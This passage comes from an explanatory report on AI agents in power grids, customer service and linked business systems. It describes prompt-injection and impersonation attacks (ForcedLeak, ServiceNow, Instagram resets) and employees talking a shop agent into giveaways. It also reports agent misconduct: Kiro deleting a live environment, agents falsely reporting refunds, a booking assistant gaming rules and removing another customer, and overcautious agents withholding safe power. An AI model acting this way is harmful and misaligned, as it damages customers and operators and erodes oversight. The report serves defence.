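The agent now receives a work order to open line A, which means disconnecting it. The agent proposes the command, and the check calculates the result before the command reaches the switch. With line A open, all 100 MW would flow through line B, exceeding the 60 MW limit, so the check blocks the action and alerts an operator. Without the check, line B would overheat, and its protective equipment would probably disconnect it and leave the town without power.

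The main advantage of the approach in *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) is that the physical check works the same way whatever made the agent propose the action, such as a typing error in the work order, a misreading of it, or a work order planted by an attacker. The check only has to calculate what the command would do, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack as a filter for hostile text does.

Rafy tested the idea on a standard model grid with 14 junctions, five generators and 20 lines. The agent could change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of the demand or do nothing. TwinGridShield blocked any action that would split the network, overload a line, push a generator past its limits or cut off too many customers. A random program, not a language model, proposed the actions. In half of the 1,000 trials, Rafy set it to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time to imitate an agent under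 attack.

The program proposed 421 unsafe actions in those 500 trials. A check of each command's format stopped none of them, because a dangerous command can be correctly formatted. A text filter stopped about half. TwinGridShield stopped all 421, blocked no safe actions, and typically took less than a thousandth of a second.

Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe and to block them, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its own rules, as Rafy acknowledges. The more useful test made the real grid differ from the model, and the table shows what share of unsafe actions then got through.

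| Difference between model and grid | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load readings wrong by up to this much | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Lines' true limits lower than recorded by this much | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

The two-line example shows why wrong limits are dangerous. If the town uses 55 MW, the check will allow the agent to open line A because line B's recorded limit is 60 MW. If line B has aged and can carry only 48 MW, it will be overloaded by 15%. Errors in load readings do less damage because readings that are too high partly offset those that are too low.

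A real utility might do better or worse than 30.1%. The model grid came without usable limits for its lines, so Rafy gave most of the busy ones a limit 35% above their normal flow. Lowering those limits by 20% leaves them only 8% above normal flow, so even a modest change could cause an overload. Lines with more spare capacity would tolerate the same error better.

### When the agent and the check share false data

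Errors introduced by an attacker won't cancel out as random errors may. Suppose somebody falsifies the load reading in the two-line example so that the town seems to use 55 MW instead of 100. The check uses the same false reading as the agent, so it calculates that line B would carry 55 MW and allows the agent to open line A. Line B then carries 100 MW, two-thirds more than its limit.

Control rooms test for bad data. If the load reading fell to 55 MW while the sensors on the two lines still showed 50 MW each, the mismatch would be obvious. But the test works only if at least one accurate reading contradicts the false ones. Local networks with a lot of solar power may not have one, because they have few sensors and much of their data comes through the cloud services of solar companies.

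Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured the problem on a simulated local power network with 123 junctions and 26 solar power systems. The operator had told some of the systems to hold back power, and requests came in to let them export more. Exporting raises the voltage, and Xia counted a request as unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere above 105% of its normal value. All 1,654 cases were close to this limit. The check had to rely on the operator's data and records, while a separate program with access to the true state of the network scored the decisions.

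With unaltered data, the standard check approved only 3% of unsafe requests. Xia then gave a hypothetical attacker control of all the solar systems' data and full knowledge of the operator's model. The check approved 95% of 147 unsafe requests, even though it included tests for bad data. In a typical case, no reported voltage had changed by more than about half a percent.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with honest data |
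|---|---|---|
| Grid model with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Same, asking the solar systems for their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Same, with independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

Stricter limits are a poor solution. A 1% margin blocked every safe request but still let through 22% of the unsafe ones, because the attacker could account for the margin. Querying the solar systems again did not help because the attacker also supplied the second response.

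The last check in the table succeeded because it used up to four readings from smart meters, which reach the utility by a separate route. It allows a request only if, at each meter,

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 105%

Suppose the true voltage is 104%, false data make it look like 103%, and the request would add 1.5 points. The standard check predicts 104.5% and approves the request. The independent check starts from the meter's 104%, predicts 105.5% and rejects it. Before an approved request is carried out in full, the independent check also applies a quarter or half of it and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

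Xia tested two ways for the operator to use the independent meter readings. Comparing them directly with the limit worked better than the more obvious method of feeding them into the software that estimates the state of the whole network. With both methods adjusted to reject about as many safe requests, direct comparison approved 8% of unsafe requests and the estimation software approved 32%. The software combined the few independent readings with many other data, and they corrected only about a sixth of the error.

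Even the independent check could be fooled, because it measured the current voltage independently but calculated the predicted rise partly from data that the attacker controlled. Attacks that exploited this got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia fixed the flaw by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands, and attacks tailored to the improved check then succeeded 20% of the time. A company buying a check with "independent verification" should therefore ask where every number in the calculation comes from.

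Wrong records can make these checks fail even without an attacker. Local networks usually have three phases, in effect three circuits that share the same poles, and a utility's records may list a solar installation on the wrong phase. With errors like this, the standard check approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent check approved 12%. The smart meters helped less here because their phase labels came from the same faulty records.

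These figures are hard to apply to a working grid. Xia deliberately chose requests near the limit, where a small error can change the answer, and the independent check would reject far fewer safe requests farther from the limit. The unsafe requests would have raised the voltage to at most 106.5%, which is bad for equipment but far from enough to cause a blackout. But reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, so this method would be too slow for urgent decisions.

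### Agents that check for themselves

In Xia's tests, language models did better than the standard check. In November 2026, Xia put three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in charge of the requests and gave them tools for estimating the network's state, reading smart meters and trying out part of a request. Their instructions did not require them to use the meters.

The three models received 174 unsafe requests across two kinds of false data, and none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit. A simple program that relied on the estimate approved all of them. The agents nearly always detected that the meters disagreed with the estimate, and they reduced the request, refused it or passed it to a person.

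They were less reliable when Xia added a note to the data stating that verification wasn't required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. When the solar systems' phase labels were wrong, Haiku caused four violations in 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet caused one and Opus caused none. The enforced independent check would have stopped every violation caused by the note and all but one caused by the wrong labels.

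The agents' caution also wasted clean electricity. With accurate data, they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release, while the trusting program, supervised by the independent check, released 96%.

In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool. They used it in 93% to 100% of cases when it was optional, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from mistakes in the check itself. It would still be risky for a utility to leave checking to the agent, because the attackers in these tests did not adapt to the agents' habits, and the tools labelled the source of each piece of data, which real control room software may not do. A compulsory check is an important safeguard against a careless agent, and it adds little work because a careful agent would usually run the check anyway.

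### What governments advise

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reason is that a model can invent plausible but false information, which might lead an operator to damage equipment or run a plant in unsafe conditions. They also worry that linking systems more tightly makes it easier for one failure to set off others.

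The agencies use "safety" to refer only to physical harm to people or property, so a language model may still summarise maintenance reports or help plan next year's budget. They don't ban AI from controlling equipment, but they advise utilities to limit active control without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and AI may be too slow for processes with strict timing.

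Much of the agencies' other advice is about how to connect AI to a plant. They prefer designs in which the operational network sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in, so an attacker who takes over the AI system can't use it to reach the pumps. This also mostly rules out agents that act on their own, because a person has to relay their recommendations to the operational network.

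Where AI changes the controls, the agencies suggest safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors, which is consistent with Xia's results. They want staff to know how to check an AI system's output by other means, such as a thermometer or their own eyes and ears. Every system needs a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. The fallback works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill.

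Utilities may also acquire AI without looking for it, because some manufacturers now build it into their equipment. Some of that equipment needs an internet connection to work. The agencies recommend contracts that disclose these features and let the operator switch them off. They also tell utilities to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI.

None of this is compulsory. The document imposes no requirements, and utilities follow it voluntarily. (The May 2026 guidance on agents, which some of the same agencies wrote, covers all kinds of organisations.)

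### The case for wider use

The companies and officials who want more AI in the grid mainly cite rising demand for electricity, much of it from AI data centres. New power plants and large customers need studies before they can connect, and these studies have become a bottleneck. Santamaria (2026), in *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs*, argues that the first utilities to plan their grids with AI are getting faster approvals, fewer outages and lower costs. Santamaria has a commercial interest in this argument as head of energy and utilities at Amazon Web Services, which sells computing and AI to utilities.

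Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools that would go beyond planning to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. These tools would be much closer to controlling grid equipment than demand forecasts are.

Delay and excessive caution have drawbacks too. A solar plant produces nothing while it waits years for a study, and an operator who doesn't trust the data will hold back solar power that the network could have carried. As more homes and businesses add solar panels and batteries, utilities will have more small decisions to make, and they may not be able to hire enough people to make them.

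This is a good argument for faster studies and better advice, which the agencies' principles hardly restrict. It is a much weaker argument for letting a language model operate switches by itself. For that, utilities would need evidence from real networks that an agent outperforms their existing software, including when some of the data are wrong. Grid-Agent, TwinGridShield and Xia's experiments all ran in simulation, and only Xia's tested language models with falsified data.

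### The Amazon outage

Cloud companies have fewer physical hazards than power companies, and some of their engineers already let agents change live systems. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one such change had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to a summary of the report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China and that the account came from four people familiar with the matter.

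Amazon disputes this version. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions in its access system. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

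The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Misconfigured permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the system but not why it did, which Amazon's post doesn't address. The post also describes the interruption as brief without giving its length. Amazon argues that an engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, though most engineers would probably hesitate before deleting something that customers were using.

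Accounts conflict over whether there was a second outage. According to The Decoder, several Amazon employees confirmed another incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, and a senior employee said that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Amazon published another correction, about outages at its online shop. It said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it, although Amazon's systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

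Quinn (2026), commenting on the two posts in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, sees them as a sign that Amazon had gone from "informing" to "coping". Amazon has a reason to play down the agent's part, since it sells Kiro to other companies. But outsiders can't easily check the anonymous employees' account, and Amazon described the damage specifically enough that customers could have contradicted it.

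After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a second person now has to approve that access. This remedy would make sense under either account. It restores the kind of human check that companies remove when they give an agent more autonomy.

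## Agents that deal with customers

A cloud company can choose which engineers use an agent, but a customer service agent has to take requests from anyone. Some of the people who write to it are confused, and some are lying about who they are. This mattered less when service chatbots could only answer questions. Now that some agents can issue refunds and reset passwords, a mistake can cost the company money or give a stranger control of a customer's account.

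### From a message to a refund

Suppose the furniture maker also sells to the public. A customer writes that one of the three cabinets she ordered arrived with a cracked door, and she wants her money back. An agent that handles the complaint on its own goes through five steps, and each can go wrong.

| Step | What the agent does | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Works out that she wants a refund for one cabinet | Arranges a replacement door |
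| Identity check | Sends a code to the email address on the order | Sends the code to an address she has just typed in |
| Record lookup | Finds the order, the price and the delivery date | Opens the order of someone with the same name |
| Policy decision | Checks the rule on damaged goods | Applies a rule that doesn't exist |
| Action | Refunds $180 to the card she paid with | Refunds $540 for all three cabinets |

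The policy decision can be hard because the customer may ask for the wrong thing. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank customer who has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a card. The rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The agent has to find this out from a collection of 698 documents. The average task in the test draws on about 19 documents and takes between nine and ten tool calls. Some of the tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't make the change.

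Companies differ in how many of the five steps they give to an agent. The technology company T-Tech has an agent that answers questions about a referral programme, which pays customers for bringing in friends. Its seven tools can read customers' records but can't change them. The agent can answer, ask a question or pass the customer to a person. Meta went further in March 2026, when it announced AI support across Facebook and Instagram. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the new system could act on accounts, whereas earlier assistants only gave information.

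### Results at T-Tech and Klarna

T-Tech has published unusually good evidence, because it randomly assigned customers to the agent or to its older scripted bot. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an eight-day test with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

| | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
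| Customers who made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Staff time per customer also fell by 30%. Reviewers found a critical error in 0.7% of a separate sample of 722 of the agent's conversations. The researchers work at T-Tech, but they acknowledge that a closed conversation isn't necessarily a solved problem, which is why the fall in repeat contacts matters. The test shows that the agent beats a scripted bot, but not how it compares with T-Tech's human staff.

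Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a company automating heavily and then bringing people back. Its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. By November 2025, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was claiming that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

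Klarna's customers complained that its AI agent gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions. The analyst Kate Leggett told CX Dive that Klarna had laid off people with institutional knowledge, and called the company "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". In mid-2025, Siemiatkowski said that people would provide VIP service while the AI handled easy questions. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a test in which Klarna recruits customers as agents, who log in when demand is high. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, June 2026) still describes a mix of AI and human agents.

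Klarna says that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with a human agent. But if the assistant gets the easy questions, it should score higher, so equal satisfaction is weaker evidence than it sounds. The figure of 853 staff measures how much work the assistant does, not how well it does it. The assistant still seems to save Klarna a lot of money, and Klarna kept it when it brought back human staff to correct how far it had automated.

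### Errors nobody provoked

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests as typical failures in customer service. An agent that invents a policy both gives wrong information and violates the company's actual policy. This can cost the company money even if the agent cannot make payments, as happened to Air Canada after its chatbot misdescribed a refund rule.

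Stoianov and colleagues found one reason agents invent things. Companies often train agents on old replies from human staff, who could see records that the agent can't, so the agent learns to state facts it has no way of checking. About a quarter of the 8,680 factual claims in T-Tech's old replies were not fully supported by anything the agent could access.

The training reward also affects how often an agent makes unsupported claims or breaks rules. When the researchers rewarded a model only for including the supported facts that human staff had mentioned, an AI judge flagged 77% of its answers for these problems. When they rewarded it only for sticking to the evidence, the judge flagged 25%, but the model addressed what the customer wanted 62% of the time instead of 87%. The version T-Tech adopted combined the two aims and added penalties for mistakes that human reviewers had found, such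 as confusing the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The judge flagged 8.6% of its answers, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.5. The tests all used conversations that the old bot had failed to finish, so the judge would probably flag a smaller share of answers to ordinary requests.

Better search would not have helped much. Giving GPT-5.5 T-Tech's entire rulebook lowered its rate only from 17.5% to 17.1%.

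Errors in the last step, the action, are harder to spot in a transcript. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 tasks in areas such as shop orders, hotel bookings and car insurance, then checked the databases instead of trusting the agent's last message. With Claude Opus 5, 96% of failures were mainly about tools. A lookup found nothing or the system refused a request, and the agent didn't recover. Sometimes agents carried on as if the step had worked, so they could tell a customer to expect a refund that nobody had issued.

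Another 2% of Opus 5's failures, or about one in 150 attempts, came mainly from a wrong change to a record. For o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, the share was 28%. Li and colleagues gave each failure only one label, so some of the tool failures may also have left wrong records.

Agents can also do too much. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) describes models that correctly order a replacement card and then file a fraud dispute that the customer never asked for. (Sierra sells customer service agents and created the tests that Shi and colleagues extended.) Models also do worse where a policy forbids something. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 86% of tasks without an explicit prohibition and 69% of tasks with one. It broke a prohibition in only 8% of the tasks that had one, so most of its failures there were of other kinds, perhaps because tasks with prohibitions are more complicated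 in general.

A correct refund can still break the rules if the agent skips a required step. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated industries such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a payment by phone, and the bank wants written confirmation. American rules require the bank to tell the customer this and give an address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute without telling the customer leaves the same database record as one that follows the rules.

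The models reached the right outcome in 69% of attempts, but they did so while following every required step in only 14%. The grading explains part of this gap. A single failed item, however minor, counted as a failure of the whole process, and the experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, not regulators or lawyers. Yu and colleagues don't treat a failure as proof that a company would have broken the law. But a bank that only checks whether disputes get filed would miss nearly all of these problems.

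### Succeeding every time

Customers with the same problem expect the same answer, so a company needs to know how often an agent gets a task right repeatedly. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the usual measure, called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If every task has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then

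pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

So an agent that is right nine times in ten has less than an even chance of treating eight customers correctly in a row.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n attempts. For example, if nine of ten attempts succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.8.

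The figure of 43% assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If an agent instead always succeeded on 90% of tasks and always failed on the rest, its average and its pass^8 would both be 90%. The next table shows that real agents fall between these extremes. It includes *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks that also counts required steps and forbidden actions.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt | If all tasks were equally hard |
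|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra's banking test | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) | 2% |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (3 attempts) | 23% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) | under 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 attempts) | under 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) | under 0.1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look about equally good on a single attempt, but Astra consistently gets the same tasks right, while Kimi-K3 often doesn't. Astra's consistency makes it much easier for a company to manage. If an agent reliably fails at changing hotel bookings, the company can send those requests to people, but it can't do that with intermittent failures. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded all 20 times on 11% of tasks and failed all 20 times on another 11%. On the other 78%, it succeeded on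 some attempts and failed on others.

Scores on the banking test have risen quickly. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 25.5% on one attempt. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Differences in how the two organisations run the test may explain part of the rise, but they are unlikely to account for a doubling within the year. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. At launch, the best score was only 39.7% even when Shi and colleagues gave models exactly the documents they needed.

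The leading models score near the maximum on older tests with simpler rules. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated three of these tests into Japanese. Claude Fable 5 completed 91% of the airline tasks, 85% of the retail tasks and 99% of the telecoms tasks.

Yano and colleagues also found faults in the original English tests. About 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, some because the agent had to guess which of several cards the customer wanted to use. A more serious fault was that the scoring left out attempts in which the model kept returning blank replies, treating them as server failures. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93% on the airline tasks under that rule and 29% once blank replies counted as failures. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because the others had a wrong answer key, an unclear task or a similar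 fault. A vendor's high score on the original tests therefore means little unless the vendor says which version it used.

In all of these tests, the customer is another AI model. In the test by Li and colleagues, the customer is also cooperative and its goal never changes, whereas real customers sometimes want things they aren't entitled to.

### Talking an agent into a discount

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Staff also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

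For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It got better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved.

However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Refunds and credits had partly replaced discounts, and a refund costs the shop more than a discount does. A company that limits only its agent's discounts could have the same problem, so it needs one limit that covers everything the agent can give away.

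Anthropic suspects that the manager was a poor check because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. It attributes the blind spots to the models' training to be helpful, which it says made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Making Claudius follow procedures helped more. It had to look up an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Its prices went up, its delivery promises became more realistic, and the weeks in which the shop lost money mostly stopped.

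Some customers still got what they wanted by making confident claims. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee told Claudius that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then got the purpose of the vote wrong and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. When Anthropic lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, they also found ways to get free items.

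The customers got these results mostly by asking, or by telling the agent something false, and never needed prompt injection in its usual form. They were colleagues playing a game, and newer models may be less gullible, so the results are weak evidence of how much a real shop would lose. But real customers have a better reason to try, since they keep the money.

### Two product flaws

Companies usually buy customer service agents as part of a larger product, and a flaw in that product can expose every company that uses it. Security researchers have disclosed two serious flaws of this kind.

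The first, ForcedLeak, was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents. Noma Security disclosed it in September 2025. An outsider could put malicious instructions into a company's public enquiry form, which saved them as part of an ordinary sales lead. When an employee later asked the agent about the lead, the agent could follow the instructions and send out customer data from the company's records. Salesforce's list of approved web addresses should have blocked this, but one address on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it. Before the disclosure, Salesforce regained control of the address and began enforcing the list more strictly. Noma did not report that criminals had used the flaw.

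In January 2026 the firm AppOmni disclosed a flaw in how ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks for large organisations, checked users' identities. ServiceNow's virtual agent used the same secret key for every customer organisation and accepted an email address as proof of identity. An outsider who knew an administrator's address could act as that administrator, skip the usual login checks and direct AI agents to make changes, such as creating a new account with full privileges. ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems in October 2025 and gave patches to organisations that run their own. It said it was unaware of any attacks that used the flaw.

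Researchers found the ForcedLeak and ServiceNow flaws before any known harm. In the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025, by contrast, attackers used keys stolen from a sales chatbot to get into many companies' data. The two flaws needed different remedies. A model that never obeyed hostile text would have stopped ForcedLeak but not the ServiceNow attack, because ServiceNow's system had already identified the attacker to the agent as an administrator.

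### The Instagram account takeovers

In 2026, criminals exploited a similar weakness at Meta before the company found it. Meta's AI support tool helped people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address. The system failed to check that the address belonged to the account, so an outsider could name someone else's account, supply a new address and receive the link.

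According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31, more than six weeks later. The notices list 20,225 affected people, but the true number may be lower, since Meta said in its letter that some of the people who used the links may have been the real owners.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hackers had briefly covered the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* names the cosmetics chain Sephora as another reported victim. The hackers claimed to have taken short account names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars. Anyone who got into an account might also have been able to read its private messages.

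News reports described hackers tricking a chatbot. In its letter, Meta insists that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate piece of code. Meta's explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat. The hackers apparently didn't need a clever argument, because the agent had permission to start a reset and nothing outside it compared the two email addresses. A more sceptical model might have refused some of the requests, but comparing the addresses in ordinary code would have blocked them all. Still, Meta had let a tool that anyone can talk to start one of the most sensitive actions on an account, so it's a stretch to say that the tool worked properly.

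Human support staff also fall for this kind of request. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are just as eager to help and as easy to trick. But a human team might have noticed the same odd request arriving repeatedly, while an agent that treats each conversation separately would have no reason to.

Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool. Accounts with two-factor authentication were safe, because logging in required a second proof, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, as well as the new password. According to NSFOCUS, some victims had no way to reach a person. A company that lets an agent handle account recovery should therefore keep a second route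 that doesn't depend on the agent, so that users the agent has locked out can still recover their accounts.

### When the customer is software

Customers have started to send their own agents, and some businesses want them to. Sacra reports that in December 2025 Klarna launched a standard format that lets AI agents find more than 100 million products. But most booking and ordering systems were built for people using a website, and an agent may use them in ways nobody planned for.

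In August 2026, a customer's AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The day after ABC News reported the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cited it as an example of *specification gaming*, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way its user didn't intend. The user wanted a place in a class but presumably didn't want the assistant to take one from somebody else.

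The gym's customer had not approved the removal, and the other person was not part of the conversation. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, especially when other people or companies are involved. This only works if the agent asks for approval first. A business can't rely on every customer's agent to do that, so it has to secure its own system against anything a customer might try.

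The business should enforce its rules on its server, where customers can't get around them. Many websites hide a button when a booking isn't allowed, which is enough to stop most people. An agent can send the request without the button, so the server has to check the booking date as well. It also has to check whose record each request would change. A gym member should be able to leave a waiting list but not take somebody else off it, whether the member or an agent sends the request. These are old rules of web security, and a human hacker could already exploit the gaps left by ignoring them. But an ordinary customer's assistant may now find those gaps by accident, and ASD warns that agents could exploit such weaknesses quickly and on a large scale.

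Identity becomes harder to check, because a login shows that an agent has a customer's password but not that the customer agreed to the purchase. For a $20 class that may not matter. For a new delivery address or a large order, the business could ask the customer directly, through a phone number or app that the agent doesn't control. It could also delay changes that are hard to reverse and notify anyone else affected. A notice to the person on the waiting list would have given the gym a chance to restore the place.

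Software customers also make inconsistent service agents more expensive. Suppose the furniture maker's agent wrongly approves 2% of invalid refund requests. A person who gets a refusal will usually give up after a try or two. An assistant told to get the money back could start fifty new conversations in an afternoon, and if the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one approval would be

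1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The assistant can do this without lying or breaking any rule. The furniture maker can prevent it by recording each refusal with the order, so that the second conversation starts from the first one's decision and only a person can change that decision.

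## How one failure spreads through connected agents

A refund agent that works alone can lose only refunds. But companies connect their agents to each other and to shared tools and records so that the agents need less help from staff to get information. An attacker can use the same connections to get from something unimportant, such as a delivery calendar, to something valuable, such as the company's bank account.

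### Working out the reach of a compromise

A company can estimate how far a failure could spread by drawing its systems as a graph, with agents, tools and data as points (called nodes) joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that A can instruct, read or act on B. The *reach* of a compromise is every node an attacker can get to by following arrows from the node they control. Security researchers already use similar definitions for ordinary permissions, according to *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025).

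Suppose the furniture maker has five nodes: a scheduling tool from an outside firm, a delivery agent, a purchasing agent, the contract files and the payment system. It starts with three arrows, and someone later adds a fourth so that suppliers get paid sooner.

| From | To | What the arrow means |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tool | Delivery agent | Can instruct, because the agent reads the tool's messages |
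| Purchasing agent | Contract files | Can read |
| Purchasing agent | Payment system | Can act on, because the agent pays invoices |
| Delivery agent | Purchasing agent (added later) | Can instruct, by reporting that goods have arrived |

The scheduling tool's reach is every node it can get to by following arrows, directly or through other nodes. With three arrows, it reaches only the delivery agent, so an attacker who takes over the tool can cause some missed deliveries. With the fourth arrow, it also reaches the purchasing agent, the contract files and the payment system, even though nobody gave it permission to pay anyone.

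A new arrow from node u to node v can create as many as

a × b

new routes, where a is the number of nodes that can reach u and b is the number that v can reach, counting u and v themselves. For the furniture maker, this is 2 × 3 = 6. In a company where 40 nodes can reach the delivery agent and the purchasing agent can reach 25, one connection could create 1,000 routes. The manager who approves it may be thinking of only one.

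An arrow showing that an agent can read a source often needs a second arrow from the source back to the agent. For example, the purchasing agent can read the contracts, so anyone who can edit a contract can plant instructions for the agent in it. How the agents are connected also affects how far a compromise can spread. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that broadcast messages from those in which agents message each other individually. If ten agents all receive each other's messages, there are 90 arrows between them, and a compromise of any agent can reach the other nine. There are only nine arrows if each agent just passes its work to the next in line, and a compromise of the last agent can't reach the others.

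Reach describes the worst case, because an arrow that depends on deceiving a model works only some of the time. If the scheduling tool's text fools the delivery agent 5% of the time, and the resulting report fools the purchasing agent 20% of the time, the whole path works 1% of the time. A stolen key, by contrast, usually works every time until someone cancels it.

### How a minor tool gets to the payments

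In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published a hypothetical procurement scenario that closely fits this model. An attacker compromises a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's access to contracts and payments. The company reviewed the agent's permissions only when it installed the agent. Other agents have since started relying on the procurement agent's output, and each has added an arrow that did not exist at the time of the review.

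The logs accurately record that the procurement agent approved the payments, and the entries look normal. An auditor would have to find out who caused it to do so, and an ordinary log may not contain that information.

The attacker also exploits the agent as a confused deputy. The agencies give a simpler example, in which a company has an agent that installs security patches and can write to files on every computer. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting evidence that the employee had no right to touch. The system checked whether the agent was allowed to delete the logs, but not whether the employee was.

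If A is the set of actions the agent may take and U is the set the requester may take, the system allowed anything in A when it should have allowed only

A ∩ U

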